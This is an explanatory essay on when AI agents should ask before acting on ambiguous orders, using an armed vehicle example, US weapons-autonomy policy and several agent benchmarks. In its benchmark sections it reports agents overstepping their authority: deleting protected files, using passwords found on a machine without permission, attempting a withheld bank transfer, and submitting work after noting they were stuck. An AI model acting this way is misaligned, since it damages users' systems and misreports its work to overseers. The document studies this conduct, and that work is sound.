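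A language model may know a great deal about armies, but it hasn't trained with this operator. It doesn't know that he said "stop" yesterday and meant "block" unless somebody gives it the record. Supporters can reply that somebody should give the agent the unit's procedures and every order the operator has given this year. That would supply much of the missing context, but the owner would still have to test whether the agent draws the same conclusions from it as a trained soldier would.

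There is no agreed way to run such a test. In 2020, R. J. Bunker assessed whether machines could satisfy the principles of mission command. He answered "no" for mutual trust, and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues keep the "no" for trust and change the other four to "yes", although they qualify understanding as "functional confidence" and initiative as "functionally bounded". They base the new ratings largely on their fictional vehicle, which they wrote to understand its orders. They also acknowledge that existing research measures only the human side of shared understanding, and that nobody has defined or measured the machine's side.

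A back-brief, in which the recipient restates an order before acting on it, can reveal some misunderstandings, but a correct one is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a soldier. The model generates the restatement and the later tool call separately, and may interpret a word like "stop" differently each time.

A human soldier who destroys the wrong truck also has to explain himself to his commander and perhaps to a court, so he has a personal reason to check when he is unsure. An agent faces no such consequence. Hepworth and colleagues argue that somebody is always responsible, because human decisions lead to every deployment. The Army has a similar rule that commanders can delegate authority but never responsibility. The commander would therefore answer for the agent's guess about the truck, even if he never learned that there was a choice.

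Commanders also identify some decisions that they may not delegate. A subordinate has no authority to make these decisions, even if he has correctly worked out what his commander would decide.

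## Leaving certain choices to a person however sure the model is

Supporters of the fourth position hold that some choices belong to a particular person, and that an agent must ask that person even when it is almost certain of the answer. They want software to treat these choices like the decisions a commander may not delegate.

Suppose the truck agent is 99% sure that the operator meant "destroy" when he said "stop", and that this probability is accurate. If a wrong shot is as bad as 1,000 interruptions, an agent following the value-of-information rule asks at 99% but fires at 99.95%. Under the fourth position, the agent asks in both cases because the operator has not ordered it to destroy anything.

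### Being sure and being authorised

Critics reply that every order needs interpreting, and that soldiers routinely act on their interpretations. If the operator did mean "destroy", then he has ordered it, so an agent that is 99% sure of his meaning is also 99% sure that it is authorized to destroy.

Supporters answer that for some decisions, a person's wish doesn't amount to authorisation. A surgeon may be nearly certain that her patient would agree to a second procedure, but outside an emergency she has to wake him and ask. A bank clerk can't move a customer's savings based on a good guess about what the customer wants. Authorisation is something the patient or customer has to do, such as signing a form, and someone else's prediction can't replace it. On this view, "stop the truck" is enough to authorise a roadblock, but an order to kill people has to be explicit.

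Asking also gives the operator a chance to change his mind. He may have meant "destroy" when he spoke but, when asked, look at the picture again and notice a child in the cab. If the agent had correctly predicted what he wanted and acted without asking, it would have fired before he saw the child.

The operator may not have the authority either. Suppose he can order vehicles to block roads, but only his company commander can approve firing. He says, "Destroy the white truck," and the agent is certain what he means. Its entropy is zero, its prediction set contains one option, and asking him what he means would not be worth the interruption. Under all the earlier rules the agent would fire, but it still needs the commander's permission.

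To enforce such a rule, someone with the right authority can list the reserved actions before the mission, and ordinary software can check every tool call against the list. The list should name physical effects, because an entry for "destroy" won't apply if the model has interpreted "stop" as "disable". If the list reserves every use of the weapon, and the vehicle disables trucks by shooting at them, four of the six readings trigger the check, because disabling or destroying either truck involves firing at it. The software holds the shot and prompts the operator with "Fire at the engine of the white truck?" An operator who wanted the green truck blocked can then see the mistake, even though the model didn't detect the ambiguity.

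The other two readings, blocking the white truck and blocking the green one, don't trigger the check. The agent can still block the wrong truck without asking, but the operator can correct that.

### What the US directive requires

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It covers armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, so it would apply to the truck agent's vehicle but not to an unarmed one. Designers must ensure the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force.

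Its clause on engagements, which are attacks on particular targets, comes closest to a duty to ask. A system must complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

For example, the operator might authorise the truck agent to fire at the white truck between 10:00 and 10:15, within 200 metres of the crossing. The truck drives off at 10:14. The agent doesn't have a clear shot until 10:17, when the truck is 400 metres from the crossing. The agent must now give up or ask the operator again.

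The clause was narrower in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the 2023 directive replaced.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to match the intentions of commander and operator | The timeframe | The timeframe, the geographic area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
| What the system does if it can't comply | Ends the engagement or "seeks" operator input before continuing | Ends the engagement or "obtains" operator input before continuing |
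| What testing, training and doctrine have to achieve | "Ensure" that systems behave this way | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| What the operator's interface has to do | Be readily understandable | Be readily understandable, for example by showing which actions the system will perform |

Under the 2012 wording, a system that sent a question and got no reply had arguably "sought" input and could carry on. It can't have "obtained" input until somebody answers. The difference would matter to a machine like the vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' story, which took its detour after its message to the commander failed. (That vehicle was carrying a casualty and not attacking anything, so the clause wouldn't have covered it.)

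"Sufficient confidence" is a weaker standard than "ensure", but probably more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a complex system will behave in a war. The interface change could help with ambiguous orders if the screen names the physical action instead of repeating the operator's verb.

### A departure that nobody detects

The clause works only if the system can detect that it has departed from the operator's intentions. It can check the time against a clock and its position against a map, but it has no similar way to check the meaning of "stop". It can only compare its action with its own record of what the operator wanted.

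If the agent guesses what the operator intends without asking, it can record the wrong intention. Suppose the operator wanted the green truck blocked, but the agent recorded "destroy the white truck". The white truck is within the area, the time is right, and the planned shot matches the record. The agent therefore has no reason to end the engagement or ask for input, and it fires. A more accurate sensor wouldn't help, because the agent recorded the wrong intention before it looked at the crossing.

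The clause also covers how a system completes an engagement, but this operator didn't intend one. The directive does aim to reduce unintended engagements, largely through design, testing and senior review. Testing could catch the truck agent's mistake, but only if testers give it ambiguous orders and know what each speaker meant. If every test order is as clear as "Destroy the white truck at grid 4471", the agent could pass every test and still misread "stop".

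An agent that guesses which target an operator meant can make a semi-autonomous weapon act as an autonomous one. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, don't need this review. Suppose an operator says "the truck" when there are two, and the agent picks one. The operator thinks he has selected the target, but the agent has made the selection, in a vehicle that officials approved as semi-autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

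People might notice a departure that the machine misses. One of the Pentagon's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, calls for systems that can detect unintended consequences and that people can switch off. But people can only step in if they are monitoring the system. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Ten officials are a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Even with good monitoring, people may not learn that the system guessed instead of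 asking until after the shot, which is too late to save the truck, though the finding can improve later missions.

### The revision due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with annual reviews to follow. One aim of the update is that AI systems should "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Supporters of the fourth position want something close to this, though the phrase doesn't specify whether an agent may infer an order to fire from a vaguer order.

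The deadline fell on 3 September. News searches on 4 December 2026 found no new directive, so the 2023 wording is the latest found, and what happened to the clause is unknown. The Pentagon may have updated the directive without publicizing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Congress may also write rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a panel's approval in July, which does not by itself make the rules law.

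The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The mission statement she quotes is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. She doesn't mention the directive, so readers can't tell from her article whether the command will work under the 2023 clause or a different one.

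### Doubt about a target and doubt about an order

The law of war already has rules for handling doubt, but they cover doubt about the target. The best known are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

- Article 50 deals with people. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.
- Article 52 deals with objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether one of them is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't.
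- Article 57 deals with precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't.

The United States signed the protocol but has never ratified it. For years, including in the 2016 edition of its *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon also rejected the presumption of civilian status as a rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual to require attackers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This brings the US position much closer to the protocol, although an attacker who has some evidence of a military target and some remaining doubt may still have more freedom under the manual.

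The truck agent might doubt its target because it can't tell whether the people in the white truck are soldiers or farmers. It can look again with a better camera, wait for them to get out, or consult intelligence reports. If the doubt remains, the legal default is to hold fire.

None of this helps the agent find out what "stop" means. Suppose the camera shows soldiers loading a mortar into the white truck. The agent now has good grounds to treat the truck as a lawful target, but the operator may still want it blocked so that his troops can capture the crew. The law permits the attack but doesn't require it. A model might easily mistake permission to attack for an order to attack, because evidence that a truck is hostile also makes "destroy" seem a more likely reading of the order.

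A misread order can also bypass the legal checks. Article 57's duty to verify targets falls on whoever plans or decides on an attack. An operator who wants a roadblock isn't planning an attack, so he has no reason to check who is in the truck. If the agent reads his order as "destroy", nobody has verified the target unless the agent does so on its own.

Armies could apply the legal presumption to orders, so that an agent unsure whether an order calls for force must assume that it doesn't. This would be a good default for an agent that can't reach its operator. Unlike a lock on the weapon, though, it would work only if the agent was in doubt, so it wouldn't stop an agent that had settled on "destroy" without asking.

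### Coding agents that exceed their authority

Nobody has published an experiment on armed agents that compares these rules, but *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in programming. It tests whether agents with access to a computer's files stay within what a harmless request authorises. The paper calls an action overeager if the request doesn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a file marked as sensitive.

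In one test, a user asked the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

An agent that asks only when it is unsure of the user's goal can still act without permission. In another case, the user asks the agent to deploy a service to a test server. The agent searches the computer's command history, finds a database password, copies it into a settings file and completes the deployment. It was right about the user's goal, but the user never gave it permission to use that password.

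Qu and colleagues then measured what happens when the request states the limits of the user's consent. They wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one contained a "Scope of consent" block, and ran Claude Code on both versions with three models. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agent did something overeager.

| Model inside Claude Code | With the consent block | Without it |
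|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% is an increase of 13 scenarios out of 76. Such a large effect suggests that agents often overstep because nobody has told them the limits of their authority, which would favour written lists.

The larger part of the study gives much weaker evidence that stating limits helps. Qu and colleagues ran 500 scenarios on 15 combinations of agent software and model, and agents did something overeager in about one in ten of the roughly 7,500 runs. The scenarios varied five features at once, including how clearly they marked the limits. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the overeager rate was 14.4% in scenarios that stated no limits and 11.8% in those that stated them explicitly. With groups of this size, chance could easily produce that 2.6-point difference. Qu and colleagues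 regard their first result as an upper bound, since they chose the 76 scenarios behind it by hand and these may be unusually sensitive to wording. Results on that smaller set were also unstable. Without the consent block, MiniMax-M2.7 had an overeager rate of 21.1% in one version of the scenarios and 6.6% in another.

The rates are probably a little too high. Two people rechecked 50 runs and upheld 19 of the 25 that the automatic judge had marked as overeager.

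Agents also broke limits that they could read. In one scenario that stated what was off limits, a folder held a file marked "do not delete" and a database script that the owner needed for legal compliance. An agent running GLM-4.6 deleted the whole folder as leftover clutter. If only the prompt reserves a choice for a person, the model may still make that choice itself. Newer models can have similar trouble. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

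The software around the model made a bigger difference than the written limits did in the 500 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an overeager rate of 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, another coding agent. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average across the three models that both programs ran, so its lower rate didn't come from doing less work. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to its habit of asking before it continues. But they had switched off the confirmation prompts in every agent, and the two programs differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much requiring the agent to ask would help.

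A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), varies whether the scenario permits an action, forbids it, or doesn't mention it. In one run where the user hadn't mentioned the passwords for a live database, Claude Code opened the file that contained the database's address and copied the address into its own work. Instructions for real tasks often leave such actions unmentioned, because people rarely think to forbid what they don't expect an agent to do.

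### When a list is too coarse or too slow

A list of reserved actions can include some that the agent should take without asking and miss others that it should ask about. If the list reserves every use of the weapon, the truck agent has to ask before shooting down a drone that is about to hit the truck. The same list lets the agent park across the only road to a hospital without asking. Qu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their benchmark, which can score only boundaries that someone can list before the run.

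Supporters reply that the list is a minimum. For anything not on it, the agent can still measure its uncertainty or weigh how useful an answer would be, so an omission leaves it no worse off than an agent with no list. The owner can also add conditions, such as letting the vehicle fire at drones but not at anything that might carry people.

However, each condition makes the rule harder to enforce. Simple code can tell whether a tool call would fire the weapon, but checking whether anyone is inside a truck requires a camera and a model, and the model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. The owner has to choose between a crude rule that the agent can't reinterpret and a finer one that depends on the agent's judgment. For shots at vehicles that may have people inside, the crude rule seems better, because it will usually lead to few unnecessary questions and a mistaken shot can't be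 undone.

The objection about speed is harder to answer. If an enemy's weapons fire within a second, an agent that waits a minute for permission may lose the vehicle. In its revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but the doctrine doesn't supply them.

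A partial solution is for a person to give permission in advance. The 2023 directive already allows for this. Some operator-supervised autonomous weapons don't need the senior review if they defend a base, a crewed platform or a deployed uncrewed vehicle and engage only equipment. A commander can decide before an attack what such a weapon may shoot at, where and for how long, so nobody has to answer a question while a missile is in the air. The commander could give the truck agent similar permission to fire at incoming drones.

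Advance permission has to be precise, or the agent must still judge whether it applies. "You may fire at any truck that refuses to stop" leaves the agent to decide whether a driver who brakes late has refused. "You may fire at the engine of any vehicle that passes the second barrier" leaves much less to interpret, but it would also cover an ambulance unless the commander thinks to exclude ambulances.

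Some emergencies will fall outside every permission. If a truck with a bomb is heading for the base, the operator is out of reach and nobody has authorised the agent to fire, the agent has to hold fire, even if it is 99% sure the operator would want it to shoot. It can try to block the road, but the bomb may still reach the base. Supporters of this rule accept the risk. They argue that a commander who knows his agents will hold fire has a strong reason to settle such cases before launch. However, he can't foresee every case.

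## Whether language models notice ambiguity and ask

A list of reserved actions can stop a shot even when the model has noticed nothing wrong with the order. The other three positions depend more on the model. To clear up "Stop the truck at the north crossing" by asking, an agent needs three abilities:

- It has to notice that the order has more than one reading.
- It has to choose to ask instead of acting on one of them.
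- It has to ask a question whose answer settles the matter.

An agent can fail at any of these steps. It may never consider the green truck. It may consider both trucks and pick the white one without asking. Or it may ask "Can you tell me more about the truck?" and learn only that the truck is at the crossing. If an agent managed each of the three steps 80% of the time, independently, it would resolve only about half of its ambiguous orders.

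### Calling a question ambiguous and answering it anyway

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie of Cornell University tested noticing and asking separately. They used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had several valid readings. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because each film version had a different actress. In the first setting, ten models answered the questions. In the second, the same models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the third, another model checked whether each answer from the first setting contained a direct answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

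The ten models rarely asked for clarification on ambiguous questions, with rates from 0.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 4.9% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Yet when they had to judge whether the same questions were ambiguous, nine of them classified more than half as ambiguous. The next table shows six of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
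|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The second column of percentages weakens the evidence that these models recognize ambiguity. GPT-4o called most ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also called most clear ones ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished between the two. An agent that asked whenever one of these two models judged a request ambiguous would interrupt its user over most clear requests. The models were weak at detecting ambiguity and didn't act on what they did detect. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, asked about clear questions slightly more often than about ambiguous ones.

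The first setting told the models to answer, which discourages questions. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead required models to choose explicitly, at each turn of a conversation, whether to clarify or answer. GPT-4.1 correctly chose to clarify on 77.7% of first turns, where every request was ambiguous. In Su and Cardie's test, the same model asked for clarification on about 0.3% of ambiguous questions. The requests were different, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. The model seems to ask much more readily when it is given the option.

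Models ask fewer clarifying questions when they are given documents. When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages to the questions, the models answered more accurately, but the rate of clarifying questions on ambiguous requests fell to between 0 and 2.4%. GPT-4o stopped asking. The passages also made GPT-4o less likely to call a question ambiguous, whether or not it was. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat relevant text as a sign that the question has an answer.

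This matters for agents because they nearly always have documents, maps or camera images to work from. A picture of a white truck at the north crossing might make the truck order seem unambiguous, even though the picture doesn't show which truck the operator meant.

Models also become more likely to answer instead of asking as a conversation goes on. In Luo and colleagues' test, a conversation reached a third turn only when the simulated user had been vague, off-topic, contradictory or wrong, so the model generally still needed to ask for clarification. GPT-4.1 correctly decided whether to ask or answer on 55.9% of these third turns. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 87.4% on the first turn to 20.9% on the third. An agent could easily accept "the one by the road" as a sufficient answer from an operator even when both trucks are by the road.

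### Gaps that appear during the work

In these two tests, the ambiguity was visible in the questions themselves. An agent at work often finds ambiguity later, as with the truck order, which looks clear until the camera shows a second truck.

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks of this kind, built at the data company Scale AI. Half were software repairs and half were database queries. Each had three to five gaps, such as a missing value, an ambiguous phrase or contradictory instructions. One task was to find the number of "quick pit stops", with "quick" left undefined. Agents could use a tool to question a simulated person, who supplied the missing information if the question matched a gap and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". An agent passed a task if any of three attempts succeeded.

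| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps its questions covered | Questions that matched a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| | GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23.0% | 38.0% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% |
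| | GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% |

These models were among the strongest of early 2026, and they could do most of the tasks when they had the necessary information. The drop in pass rates overstates how poorly they asked questions, though, because a task fails unless the agent resolves every gap. An agent that has an independent 62% chance of covering each of four gaps covers all four in only 15% of attempts. The share of gaps covered is a better guide to how often a model notices a gap and asks about it. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did reasonably well on database tasks, but no model reached 40% on software tasks.

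An agent has to inspect its environment before it can notice this kind of gap. When Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks with no way to inspect the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 63% to 11%. Many agents don't inspect carefully. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) describes coding agents that were supposed to delete an irrelevant file. They didn't check which other files depended on it, and removed the wrong one. The benchmark doesn't measure whether agents ask questions, but an agent that acts before checking won't know there is something to ask about.

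The model families failed in different ways. Elfeki and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failures by cause. On the database tasks, between 76% and 88% of the GPT models' reasoning failures came from applying a wrong belief. Having someone to ask changed little, because these models rarely detected that information was missing. Teaching them to ask more often wouldn't help much if they still didn't detect this. Claude Opus 4.6 detected missing information more often but didn't always act on this. In 45% of what the paper calls its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

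### Which kinds of doubt lead to a question

An owner would want the truck agent to ask most readily about the things that matter most. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether agents do this. They took 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service, and based each on a documented incident, security flaw or behaviour of a real tool. They then wrote 32 versions of each request, 2,208 in all, which varied in three respects:

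- how clearly the request stated the intended action;
- how precisely it identified the object to act on, from a full name to a phrase like "the old one";
- whether the action affected a contained test area or a shared system that other people relied on.

Only the wording varied, so any change in the agent's behaviour came from the wording. A program then compared the system's state before and after the run. An agent had overstepped if it acted on the wrong object or did more than the job required.

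| Agent software and model | Asked | Did the right thing and no more | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range for runs that crossed a boundary, 55.8 to 67.8%, but according to the introduction, this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3%, as in the table. Some of the 2,208 requests name their object exactly, so these aren't error rates for ambiguous requests alone.

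DeepSeek-v4 almost always acted, so it both did the right thing and overstepped more often than the other models. It would have ranked first on a test that counted only finished jobs.

How precisely the request identified its target made the largest difference. When the request named the object exactly and the agent acted, the agent did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest references, that fell to 8.6%, and the agent acted on a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs where it acted. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from what they could see without checking which one the user meant.

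Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but they responded much less to danger. Claude Code with Haiku asked in 42.0% of runs when the action affected a contained area and in 47.1% when it affected a shared system. Across all five combinations, the share of runs in which the agent acted barely changed, from 65.5% to 64.0%.

Vagueness about the action itself had an uneven effect. Across four levels, from clearest to vaguest, Claude Code with Haiku asked in 30.2%, 33.9%, 63.1% and 49.6% of runs. The vaguer levels also hinted that the system was in live use, so vagueness wasn't the only thing that varied. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can see and list the candidates. A vague purpose gives it no such list, and danger alone doesn't indicate that any fact is missing.

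If that is right, the truck agent will tend to ask "The white one or the green one?" because both trucks are visible. Nothing at the crossing prompts it to ask what "stop" means, which is the more important question because the answer determines whether people die.

The weak response to danger is also a problem for the rule that an agent should ask when the answer is worth the interruption, because that rule requires far more caution when a mistake would do more harm. Liu and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in July 2026. The 17 models they tested correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something and in 61.8% of tasks that called only for a report. In one simulated case, three of the models tried to send a $5,000,000 bank transfer that they should have withheld, and the transfer failed only because the account lacked the funds. Models do respond to some drawbacks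 of asking, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when Pu and colleagues described its user as a busy executive. But that description made the user's impatience explicit, and an agent usually has to work out for itself how much harm a wrong action would do.

### Searching for an answer that only the user has

A careful agent looks things up before asking anyone, and most of the information that customer-service agents need is in a database. This habit causes problems when the agent doesn't know what the user meant.

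Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested eleven models on 211 research questions, most of them in Chinese. Each question took a series of searches to answer, and one to three of the steps were ambiguous. A description might fit several people or several editions of a work, or it might contain a factual error. When given no hint that questions could be unclear, the best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, got 43.1% of the final answers right, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 39.8%. With the ambiguities removed, Doubao got 71.4% right and Gemini 81.0%.

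The questions contained 2.2 ambiguities on average, but even Doubao asked only 0.84 times per question. (A model that went wrong early might never reach the later ambiguities, so it didn't miss a chance to ask every time.) Tao and colleagues compared what happened at the ambiguous links, averaged over nine models:

| What the agent did | Share of links it got right |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
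| Guessed directly | 56.5% |
| Searched at length, then guessed | 51.9% |

An agent that guessed at each of three ambiguous links, with a 56.5% chance of being right each time, would get all three right about 18% of the time, compared with 81% for an agent that asked.

Tao and colleagues consider the last row the most important. They argue that an agent that keeps searching has probably seen several candidates, so it has noticed the problem but failed to ask about it. However, harder links may cause more searching, which would lower the success rate in that row whatever the agent noticed. The difference between the two kinds of guess is also small, and one of the nine models, MiniMax-M2.7, did slightly better after long searches. The advantage of asking is much larger and appears in every model.

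The kind of ambiguity mattered here too. Models generally detected factual errors more easily, because the search results contradicted the question. When several candidates fitted equally well, nothing in the results looked wrong. Similarly, however long the truck agent studies the crossing, every picture will be consistent with both trucks.

### Good questions and wasted ones

A model that rarely asks questions may still ask useful ones. In Tao and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 89.5% of them resolved the ambiguity. MiniMax-M2.7 asked 0.61 per task, and 60.7% of those resolved it. Qwen's percentage is rough because it is based on only about 15 questions, but the contrast suggests that recognising when to ask and phrasing a useful question are separate abilities.

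In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) focused on phrasing. They told eleven coding agents to clarify anything unclear, so the comparison mostly doesn't test whether agents decide to ask. They used GPT-4o to make three unclear versions of each of 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing technical requirements, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user answered the agents' questions.

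Over a whole conversation, GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing requirements, Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93.0%, and Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3%. Aider, a coding program running GPT-5, recovered only 39.6%, so a strong model doesn't guarantee good questions when it runs inside software that adds its own instructions.

On average, GPT5-Coder took 1.5 turns to obtain a requirement and Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4. GPT5-Coder tended to ask for everything it needed in one message, such as the type of data and the order in which to sort it. Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the type of data, wait for the reply, and only then ask for the sorting order. The truck agent could make the same mistake by asking "The white truck or the green one?" and, after the reply, "Block, disable or destroy?" With a slow radio link, the operator might lose the truck during the second wait.

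Li, Wu and Chang conclude that vague terms are harder for agents than missing information. Vague words also misled Gemini 3 Flash in Pu and colleagues' office tasks. However, one of Li, Wu and Chang's comparisons supports their conclusion only weakly. When GPT-4o wrote code without asking anything, it succeeded on 6.7% of problems with a vague term, 9.8% with a missing goal and 10.4% with missing requirements. Differences that small could be due to chance. All three rates are far below the 89.0% that GPT-4o achieved on the same problems once they were clear.

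Agents can also ask irrelevant questions. On the software tasks in Elfeki and colleagues' test, nearly three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.6's questions matched no gap, which would tire an operator. Fewer than a third of GPT-5.3-Codex's questions were irrelevant, but it found only a quarter of the gaps, a dangerous shortfall.

### Models that ask too much

Most of these tests reward asking because every task in them has something to ask about. An agent that responded to every instruction with a question would score well on many of them but be useless in practice.

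Liu and colleagues guard against this by pairing tasks. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in one version and holds back in the other, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.5% of 263 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly in 65.4% of the others. Opus scored 76.5% and 79.0% on these tasks, respectively, and was the only model better at holding back than at acting. On average, the 17 models scored 80.6% when they should act and 59.1% when they shouldn't.

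These figures don't measure how often agents ask, because refusals also count as holding back. But they show that many failures weren't due to a lack of information. In tasks where the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the agents that wrongly went ahead had already received it in a tool's output.

Luo and colleagues describe a consistent bias towards answering too early, but in some of their results models failed to answer when they should have. Two of their six types of simulated user should have received an answer on the second turn, one because they had given precise information and the other because they had refused to say more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the right decision only 36.8% of the time with precise users, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 14.5% of the time with users who refused. Averaged over the ten models, decisions were correct 77% of the time with vague users and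 44% with users who refused.

The same kind of model that almost never asks for clarification on a trivia question can keep questioning a user who has already given a full answer. This is partly due to scoring. Luo and colleagues count a second question to someone who has refused to clarify as a mistake, which makes sense for a chatbot. But if an operator won't say whether "stop" means "destroy", asking again is better than firing on a best guess.

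### Explanations for the guessing

The most common explanation for why models guess instead of asking is that training rewards guessing. Human raters prefer responses that look helpful, so according to Su and Cardie, a model learns not to express uncertainty. Elfeki and colleagues also blame benchmarks. A standard coding test supplies a complete description and checks only the result, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly gets the same score as one that asked. Ji and colleagues think that rewarding completed tasks selects for a bias towards action.

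None of these papers compares models that differ only in how their developers rewarded them during training, so the explanation remains an inference. One result from Liu and colleagues fits it. Within a given model, success on the half of a pair that called for acting went with slightly less success on the half that called for holding back, with an average correlation of −0.10. If models guessed because they weren't capable enough, those that were better at a task should also be better at recognizing when not to do it.

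Familiarity with a task might also encourage models to guess. Elfeki and colleagues found that every model's questions covered fewer than half of the gaps in the software tasks. They suggest that models know so much about common programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution without noticing it. Database queries depend on a particular company's definitions, which a model can't have seen before. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found far more gaps in the database tasks than in the software tasks. But the two GPT models found more gaps in the software tasks, which familiarity alone can't explain.

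The software around the model also affects how often it asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex, its maker's own program, and in 10.5% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user. In OpenCode, the model more often stopped without asking and left a plan or a trial run.

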